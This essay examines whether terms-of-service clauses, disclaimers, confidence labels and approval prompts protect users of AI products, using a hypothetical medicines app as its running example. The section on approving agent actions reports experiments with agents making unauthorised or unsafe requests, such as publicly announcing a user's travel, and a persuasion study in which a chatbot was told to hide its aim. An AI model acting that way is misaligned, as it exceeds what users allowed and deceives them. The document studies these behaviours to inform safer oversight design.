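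Older people did no better when Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*. Of 500 people aged 50 or over, 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. In both experiments, people opened the documents far more often than real shoppers do, perhaps because they knew they were in a study.

In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a compulsory warning inside the product protected 210 of 10,000 users. If the warning were in the terms instead, and 0.1% to 0.2% of users opened them, as among the shoppers, it would reach 10 to 20 people. If the same proportions as before understood it and acted on it, it would protect two to four. Even this estimate assumes that everyone who opens the terms finds the sentence about doses.

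### Whether prominence helps

*Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) found that making licence terms harder to miss did little to increase readership. It compared sites that only linked to their licence with sites where buyers had to click "I agree" beside the link. Among shoppers who had started to check out, 4 of 4,485 (0.09%) opened the licence on sites that only linked to it, and 2 of 381 (0.5%) did on sites that required the click. Across six ways of counting visits, the compulsory click raised readership by an average of 0.36 percentage points. These estimates rest on a handful of readers, so the true effect could be several times larger and still be small. If 0.5% of users opened the medicines app's terms, a clause in them would protect about 11 users in 10,000.

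Some companies put the whole agreement on the screen, so users don't have to open anything to read it. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro examined records from about 2,500 software users and found that they spent a median of six seconds on a compulsory licence screen, which is enough time to read about 30 words.

The few people who read the terms don't seem to act on them either. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that readers bought the software regardless of how one-sided its terms were. She had already argued that shoppers skip the licence because they expect to gain little from reading it, not because it is hard to reach. For most clauses they may be right, since few buyers ever have a dispute with a software company. A warning about wrong doses would matter more to a patient, but a patient who expects ordinary legal text has no reason to look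 for it.

### Reading the terms of four companies

Suppose the patient had to accept separate terms from the AI developer, the company that hosts the model, the app firm and the app store. A post on Oxford Law Blogs describes a collection of 861 terms-of-use documents that fifty prominent platforms issued between 1999 and 2025. The documents contain about 6.87 million tokens in total, or roughly 8,000 each. The table treats each token as a word and assumes a reading speed of 250 to 300 words per minute, the range that Bakos and colleagues used.

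| Assumed length of each company's documents | Total for four companies | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| A software licence of 2,277 words | 9,108 words | 30 to 36 minutes |
| Platform terms of 8,000 words | 32,000 words | 1 hour 47 minutes to 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Platform terms, plus a privacy policy that takes 30 minutes | 32,000 words and four privacy policies | 3 hours 47 minutes to 4 hours 8 minutes |

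If a token is closer to three-quarters of a word, the middle estimate falls to about an hour and a half. It would also be lower for a small firm with short terms. The patient would usually accept only the terms of the app firm and the store, because the developer and the host contract with businesses. Two sets of platform terms would still take about an hour to read.

In 32,000 words of terms, the 18-word warning about doses suggested earlier would make up about one word in 1,800.

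### Why an unread click is binding

American courts generally consider whether the company gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its online terms and whether the user did something that clearly showed agreement. If both happened, the terms can bind a user who never read them.

In two leading cases, the same federal appeals court applied California law and reached opposite results. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by clicking a "Download" button. They would have had to scroll further down the page to see the only reference to the licence. The court held that a reasonably careful person would not have known about the terms, so the users were not bound by the arbitration clause. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), a passenger had registered on his phone. Beneath the registration button there was a short notice that creating an account meant agreeing to the linked terms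 of service. He said he hadn't noticed the link or read the terms. The court held that he had agreed to arbitrate anyway, because the screen was uncluttered and a reasonable phone user would have seen the notice.

Neither case depended on what the user understood. Contract law judges agreement mainly by outward conduct, because neither party can see what the other is thinking. If agreement required understanding, people could escape any term they disliked by not reading it, and companies could not rely on contracts with millions of customers. Courts do refuse to enforce some grossly unfair terms, and they would certainly refuse to enforce one that took away a child.

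Critics reply that the choice is fictional. *ALI's Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, a critique of a proposed summary of this area of law, argues that courts have recently relaxed the rules and now bind consumers after minimal notice and a chance to read the terms.

For the medicines app, a click like Meyer's could send a patient's claim to arbitration. Agreeing to the terms is separate from being adequately warned, and a jury could find that a sentence on page nine was not an adequate warning. The arbitration clause may therefore change where and how the patient can bring a claim without making a wrong dose less likely to cause harm. A child whose parent uses the app has usually not agreed to any terms.

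### Consent in medicine and data protection

Doctors have to do more than obtain a signature. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. required doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider important. Some US states instead require doctors to disclose what other doctors would. The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court said that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks in terms they can understand, and that reciting technical information and collecting a signature do not meet this duty.

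A doctor can ask a patient to explain the risk back and correct any misunderstanding. An app firm with ten million users cannot do this in person, but before its software first answers a patient's question about a dose, it could ask the patient one question, such as what to check before taking a tablet. The firm would lose some impatient customers, but the answers would be better evidence of understanding than a click.

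The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, falls between the two. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a written request must be in plain language and clearly separate from other matters. A pre-ticked box does not count as consent. If the medicines app relies on consent to process health details, the consent must also be explicit. One "I agree" to the whole terms of service would not be enough. But like the consent clauses in developers' contracts, these rules cover personal data, not the risk of a wrong dose.

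Even under the GDPR's standard, people are asked to click on a great many consent notices. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that more than 60% of popular European websites showed cookie notices and that people quickly tired of them. In its three experiments, with over 80,000 visitors to a German website, the notice's position and the type of choice it offered changed what people did. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised cookie banners and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not push them to. When an option took extra clicks to reach, people shifted strongly towards easier ones. A record of consent is therefore weak evidence of what someone wanted if moving a button would have changed their choice, though some people who accept may not mind cookies.

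### How people learn to click

People may also learn from licence agreements to accept other requests without reading them. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Users accepted more often the more the dialog resembled a licence agreement. Polite wording reduced acceptance, as did buttons that made clear the decision was voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell inferred that compulsory dialogs had trained people to click through anything similar. This is surprising because users of a privacy tool presumably care more than most people about what they agree to.

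Brain imaging shows how quickly habituation can begin. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed computer security warnings to people in a scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second showing and kept falling. Less activity doesn't prove that someone will ignore a warning, since a familiar image takes less effort to recognise. Vance and others therefore added a field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Over three weeks, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance lost much less of their effect.

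The 2018 study also scanned people over a five-day working week and found that attention partly recovered between days. This favours showing warnings rarely. If the medicines app prints the same warning under every reply, including replies about opening hours, a patient will probably have stopped noticing it by the time a reply mentions a dose.

### Warnings that people obey

Web browsers provide the best evidence that on-screen warnings can work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure, but 70% of Chrome's.

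Browser warnings differ from licence agreements in several ways. A browser warning is about one particular site and interrupts people just as they are about to open the dangerous page, whereas a licence describes events that may never happen. The user can easily go back and usually find the same thing elsewhere, while the only alternative to accepting a licence is to go without the product. The browser also blocks the page unless the user chooses to continue, so someone who does nothing stays safe.

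Design accounts for part of the gap between browsers. When Google showed some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's certificate warning, fewer of them continued past it. Google later redesigned Chrome's own warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The redesign was also meant to help people understand the threat, but it largely failed to do so. People can evidently follow a good warning without understanding it, so the earlier formula, which counts only those who understand, would miss many of the people the redesigned warning protected.

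Familiarity with a site weakens even these warnings. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited but were less predictable about sites they knew. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people just after they had seen a real warning. People gave many different reasons for ignoring it, none of them dominant, so habituation does not fully explain why people ignore warnings. Some of the reasons may have been sound, since certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites.

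The medicines app could copy most of this design. It could hold back any reply that contains a dose, ask the patient to check the number against the label, and offer a button that calls a pharmacist. But patients would need to have the label with them and find an open pharmacy, and each of these is much harder than going back to the previous page.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents have introduced a new kind of consent by clicking. An agent may ask the user for permission before it deletes a file or sends a message. Like a browser warning, the request is specific and arrives just before the action. But it can appear dozens of times a day, and refusing usually delays the user's own work.

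Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably for harmless commands. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

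Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. People in two academic experiments were more cautious.

| | Anthropic | Yan (2026) | Hossain and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry | 20 volunteers |
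| Unsafe or unauthorised requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Share of those requests approved | 86.4% | 40.3% | 55.0% |

How often suspicious requests appeared (the middle row) may explain much of the difference. People who see one every minute or two have reason to stay alert, while a programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one appears. Ordinary use is closer to Anthropic's test. The requests also varied in seriousness. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 88% of this group let the agent make a call to an airport that they hadn't asked for, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

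Yan also tested whether people would do better by setting rules in advance. For actions such as spending money or deleting files, another 35 participants chose whether the agent should always act, never act or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions outside the task, they approved 66.8%, a higher rate than among people who had approved or refused every action individually. They had seen fewer requests, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference. They may have assumed their rules already protected them.

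More informative approval prompts seem to help people refuse unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues gave separate groups of 20 people different amounts of information. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. The rate was 32.5% for those who saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps and the user's original instructions, and 24.2% when the screen also stated the consequence, for instance that an attachment contained data the user had said not to send. Most of the improvement came from adding the log and instructions, and the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people refused slightly more legitimate requests.

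Many current prompts give users little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver work, not a preference. A company could therefore be wrong to treat a long record of approvals as permission to stop asking.

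People who approve every action can still be paying attention. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. Some had apparently moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, although they may be objecting to the approach rather than to a danger.

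If the medicines app gained an agent that could reorder prescriptions, a prompt reading "Approve order?" would soon become routine. A prompt reading "This orders 10 mg tablets. Your last prescription was for 5 mg" would give the patient a reason to stop. But the software would have to detect the discrepancy before showing that warning, so it could also hold the order until a pharmacist had looked at it.

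## What experiments show about warnings on AI products

Suppose the medicines app does show the developer's warning beside the answer. The patient may notice it, trust the answer less, check the dose, and reject wrong doses while still accepting right ones. Only the last of these outcomes prevents harm, but experiments often measure one of the others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI systems that can give wrong answers. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answers, but few measured whether people doubted or checked them.

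Accepting correct answers matters because most answers are correct. Suppose one dose in 100 is wrong, and a warning makes patients reject an extra tenth of all answers. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject one more wrong dose and 99 more correct ones. If the warning instead made them check an extra tenth of answers against the label, they could still catch one wrong dose, and would make 99 unnecessary checks. Lowering trust is therefore much less useful than getting people to check.

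### Standing disclaimers

ChatGPT shows all its users a line saying that it can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't see it.

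The title makes a stronger claim than the data support. The margin of error is so wide that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The students also gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people in similar experiments usually give an adviser, so they had little room to become more cautious. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the experiment couldn't show whether the warning helped anyone catch an error.

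People can notice a label without being affected by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8% of this group remembered the label, but their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no label. The study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

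The likely reason is that people already knew what was on the label. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. "AI can make mistakes" may have the same weakness now that so many people have read it or seen an AI make a mistake. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that even fairly specific disclaimers, such as a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, did not reliably lead writers to edit the AI's text more often.

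An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues, 2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers, some of which contained invented information. A warning about possible inaccuracies helped people detect the inventions without making them significantly more doubtful of the genuine answers. But these people had been asked to judge accuracy, whereas a patient using the app wants to know how many tablets to take. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people trying to complete a task seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

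*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that disclaimers can even increase trust, because some people take them as a sign of honesty. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The study had 52 respondents, and the claim rests on their written comments. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much respondents said it influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.26 out of 5 when there was a banner at the top of the text and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are poor evidence of what the disclaimers did.

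### Warnings that tell people something new

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested a fuller disclosure, in which a third group saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. People also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. We can't tell from the experiment which part of the disclosure mattered most, and the effect might weaken once people had seen such disclosures many times.

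However, new information doesn't always reduce an AI's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both versions slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the version and the type of trust. But neither made people more willing to apologise or make amends, or reliably less convinced that they were in the right. A small benefit is still possible, since the margin of error included a fall of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

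Both warnings would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only trust. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the warnings did not change. People may also want to believe a chatbot that says they were right, whereas most have less at stake in its view of a government policy. Patients have no such wish to believe a wrong dose, so a specific warning about doses might work better than one about flattery.

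An experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, provides the most relevant support for specific warnings. In three kinds of task, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail were better at finding its errors and judging when to rely on it. An example of such a description would be "This assistant sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms." Blanchard and colleagues consider such information more promising than general warnings, which had the weakest and most mixed results in their review, but caution that there is still little evidence.

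### Uncertainty about a particular answer

Warnings can also be specific to a single answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool that was sometimes wrong. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

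Confidence labels have since had smaller effects in a much larger experiment. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. For one of the three questions, about the blood-pressure drug labetalol, the correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Across all three topics, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at 3.63. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, ratings also differed by about 0.15 points between high and low confidence.

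Low-confidence labels reduced the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. This is unsurprising because Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to both, so the labels gave people no real information about which answers were wrong. Participants also couldn't check the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would have prompted them to do so. It does show that people shift their opinions slightly toward the label, which would help only if the label were usually right.

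Suppose the medicines app had software that flagged 80% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, it would flag 80 wrong answers and 990 right ones. Patients who checked only the flagged answers would check about one in nine and could catch 80% of the errors. But about 93% of their checks would find nothing wrong, so they might start to ignore the flags. The unflagged answers would include 20 wrong ones, which patients might check less carefully than if there were no flags.

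People can also misread expressions of confidence. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, or as the share of the answer that was accurate. An "85% confident" answer about a dose could therefore lead some patients to check it and others not to.

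In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded what people did as well as what they thought. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, links to sources and a search panel. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each participant saw either one of three displays of the AI's uncertainty or no display.

| Display of uncertainty | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
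|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Scoring each reasoning step made people less confident in their own answers, but also less likely to check. People who saw these scores opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% among people who saw no uncertainty display. Some may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

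This drop in checking did not noticeably increase mistakes, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking did little good. One participant who reported checking carefully got half of the answers right, no better than guessing. Comparing a dose with a printed label is much easier, so a display that discouraged checking could do more harm in the medicines app. The AI's confidence scores were also often too high, as such estimates tend to be, and more accurate scores might have helped more.

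Jessica Bo and colleagues found in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) that making people more cautious doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. They gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. The advice came with a disclaimer, had uncertain words highlighted, or left people to work out the answer from it. These measures made people follow bad advice less often, but generally did not make them better at telling when to follow the AI.

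### Getting people to check

Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The people in Villavicencio's experiment opened links fairly often, but they had the links in front of them and half of the answers were wrong. A patient whose app is right 99 times out of 100 has less reason to check.

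Making answers easier to check seems to help more than explaining them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, found that people relied less on wrong answers when those answers came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five other studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking was easier than solving the problem without help.

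Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an answer. For example, the software may withhold the AI's recommendation until the user has committed to a judgement. According to *AI Watchdog*, these designs have reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such designs failed, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These designs also have a commercial drawback. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

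The medicines app could use a light version of this idea by asking the patient to type in the dose printed on the label before showing its own answer. It could then interrupt only if the two numbers differed. But some patients would type anything to get past the question, and a few labels would be wrong.

### Warnings in the model's own answers

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that warned about invented answers only on its login page, whereas ChatGPT shows its warning beside the box where people type. When a deployer hides a warning this way, the developer can still warn users in the model's answers. In Kim's experiment, a few words of doubt at the start of an answer changed what people accepted, which suggests that answers could be a good place for a warning.

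AI models' answers to medical questions have become less likely to include a disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models from five developers, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement like "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

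The downward trend in disclaimers is clear, but the starting point is uncertain because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where the rate could hardly fall further. Sharma and colleagues also report a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but their results for the four individual models from 2025 average about 10%, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image.

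Sharma and colleagues could not determine why disclaimers declined. Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. More accurate models may need fewer, but patients who have learned to expect correct answers may be less likely to notice a rare error.

A newer study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,055 answers about mental-health cases from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer saying that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to advise, but 85% recommended consulting a professional. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count that recommendation as a disclaimer. The two studies also used different questions and methods, so the 11% is not evidence that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025. The 85% may be somewhat too high, because the AI that classified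 the answers found this recommendation more often than human readers did in a sample that both examined.

The frequency of disclaimers varied greatly between models, even those from the same developer. When patients described their own problems, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of answers, the later Qwen 3.7 Plus in 51%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a professional in a rounded 100% of answers to patients, but almost never included a statement that it wasn't a professional itself. A deployer that switches models could therefore remove most of its product's disclaimers without knowing.

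Advice to see a professional tells the patient what to do, but patients may take "talk to your doctor" as the next step in getting treatment rather than a reason to doubt the answer. Warren and colleagues included this advice in both the right and the wrong answers about labetalol, so their experiment can't show whether it made people more careful.

Models also protect patients by leaving out risky details. Flathers and colleagues looked at answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a drug for binge-eating disorder. Of the answers to questions in a clinician's style, 70 of 240 gave a dose, compared with only 4 of 265 answers to questions from a patient or carer. Of those 265, 191 mentioned a prescriber.

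These protections were less common when the person asking seemed to be a clinician. When the same cases were written in a clinician's shorthand, the share of answers recommending a professional fell from 95% to 66%, and the share with a disclaimer fell from 14% to 6%. An app that rewrote patients' questions as clinical notes before sending them to the model could accidentally lose many of the warnings. Both research teams tested models directly through developers' APIs, and Flathers and colleagues included no instructions from a deployer, so patients using finished products may see more or fewer warnings.

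### Reminders that a companion is not human

New York and California require companion chatbots to disclose in some form that they are not human. Concern about such chatbots grew after the deaths of several young people who had used them. The hope is that reminders will make users less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or less likely to follow any harmful advice it gives.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot may do little for those who knowingly seek one out for conversation, and could increase the distress of those who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Someone whose only confidant is a chatbot might take the message as a reminder of being alone. They don't reject reminders altogether, but want researchers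 to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026).

Their first point fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, in which nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Some users value a companion for not being human. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots, includes a user who said they could speak freely because no real person was there to judge them. However, in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people revealed somewhat more to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they knew it was an AI. Reminders might therefore make some people less open, which could protect their privacy but also discourage them from mentioning a crisis.

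It is also unclear whether seeing a chatbot as human causes harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This suggests that reminders might matter more for these users, but the trial did not test reminders. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites a study in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. If that holds for companions, reminding users that the chatbot is often wrong might be more useful than reminding them that it is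 not human.

Among these experiments, the closest test of a reminder is the simplest banner Ibrahim and colleagues used, which read "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect on trust, on how understood and cared for people felt, or on what they planned to do about their conflict. It showed no sign of weakening their bond with the chatbot. But the participants were new to the chatbot and exchanged only eight messages each with it. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year could react very differently, and a message that interrupts the conversation every three hours differs from a banner that is always visible.

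Much less is known about children and people in crisis. All of the large experiments described here recruited adults, and none was designed for people in danger. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character Technologies, knew that his chatbot was not a real person. A message above their chats also said that everything the characters said was made up. His case shows that a child can know the facts and still become deeply attached, though one case can't show that reminders never help. Some users in the teen-relevant accounts felt guilty about leaving their chatbot or pursuing relationships offline, and telling them that it isn't human may not resolve that guilt.

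Taking the chatbot away from people in crisis, or making it seem colder, could also harm them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) suggests that companions may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress. A reminder that also offered a crisis line or helped users contact someone they trust would give them an alternative to the chatbot. Researchers could compare this kind of message with a plain reminder among long-term users, measuring distress and whether people sought help. They would need trained staff ready to step in, and could not ethically withhold crisis support from a comparison group.

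## Whom a warning protects when users do not read it

Someone who never reads a warning may still benefit from it. Careful buyers may avoid a product until its maker improves it for everyone, journalists may publicise the problem, or the maker may fix the problem to avoid disclosing it. If a company promised to warn people and didn't, a regulator or an injured user may be able to use the broken promise against it. Since so few users read and act on warnings, these indirect benefits are the strongest argument for pass-through duties. Critics claim instead that an unread warning mainly protects the company that wrote it.

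### Careful buyers

The law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde set out the argument about careful buyers in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). In a mass market, sellers usually can't tell careful buyers from careless ones, and writing a separate contract for each group would cost too much. A seller that wants the careful buyers' business therefore has to offer everyone the same good terms. Schwartz and Wilde concluded that lawmakers should ask whether enough buyers compare products, not whether the typical buyer is well informed.

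How many customers must be ready to leave before a firm improves its product depends on what the improvement costs. Suppose a firm earns a margin *m* on each of its *N* customers, a safety feature costs *c* per customer, and a share *s* of customers would leave without it. The firm earns N(m − c) with the feature and N(1 − s)m without it, so the feature pays only if s × m is greater than c. If the medicines app earns $20 a year per user and a dose check costs $1, more than 5% of users must be ready to leave. If only 0.2% are ready to leave, about the share of software shoppers who opened a licence, the firm will spend no more than 4 cents per user.

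Bakos and colleagues made a similar estimate for software companies, based on the cost of offering one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support. They found that sellers would do better to lose every buyer who had read the licence than to offer the term. This would probably still be true if ten or even a hundred times as many people read it. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example, about a third of buyers were informed.

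The calculation is more favorable for safety features that cost about the same however many people use the product. If the dose check costs a total of $100,000 a year, an app with ten million users spends one cent per user, and even 0.2% of them could make the check worthwhile. An app with 100,000 users would have to spend $1 per user, and the firm would leave the check out.

But careful users can reward a safer app only if they can recognise one. Schwartz and Wilde mainly considered buyers who know roughly what varies between products, such as the price or the warranty. They largely set aside buyers who don't know that a danger exists, and gave the side effects of drugs as an example. A patient who has never heard of a model confusing milligrams with micrograms won't compare apps on that point. Their argument also depends on sellers treating all buyers alike, but an app could detect who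 opens its safety page and give only those users extra checks. The argument applies best where some customers are businesses. A hospital can ask for error rates before it buys, and a firm that improves its software for the hospital will probably use the same software for everyone else.

In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Schwartz and Ian Ayres later proposed a remedy that requires less reading. Sellers could enforce unfavourable terms that consumers don't expect only if they displayed those terms in a standard warning box, with the most important first. Terms that match consumers' expectations could stay in the small print. Under a similar rule for AI products, users would still have to read the box, but the microgram problem would be at the top and "AI can make mistakes" would probably not appear in it.

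### Journalists, researchers and regulators

Outsiders can turn a technical disclosure into something people use. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the examples of environmental groups that rank polluters and consumer groups that rank airlines. A stronger example comes from San Francisco, where the review site Yelp began to show the city's existing hygiene scores to people choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor conditions reduced these intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second.

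An app store could show dosing error rates in the same way, but it would need to know which model each app runs on and have test results for that version. Companies often don't have to publish either. Outsiders can do much more when a warning is public. For example, when Senator Gillibrand's office wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about AI toys, it could quote OpenAI's own advice about children under 13, even though parents buying the toys had probably never seen it.

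Publication alone may achieve little. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe American states' attempts to make hospitals disclose medical errors. Often only an expert could tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome, some records stayed scattered in county courthouses, and most patients ignored the report cards that were published. A wrong answer from an AI model can be just as hard to identify. Weil and colleagues also caution that outside groups have their own agendas. A toy that tells a child where to find knives makes a better news story than an app that occasionally misplaces a decimal point, although the app may injure more people.

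### Companies that would rather improve than warn

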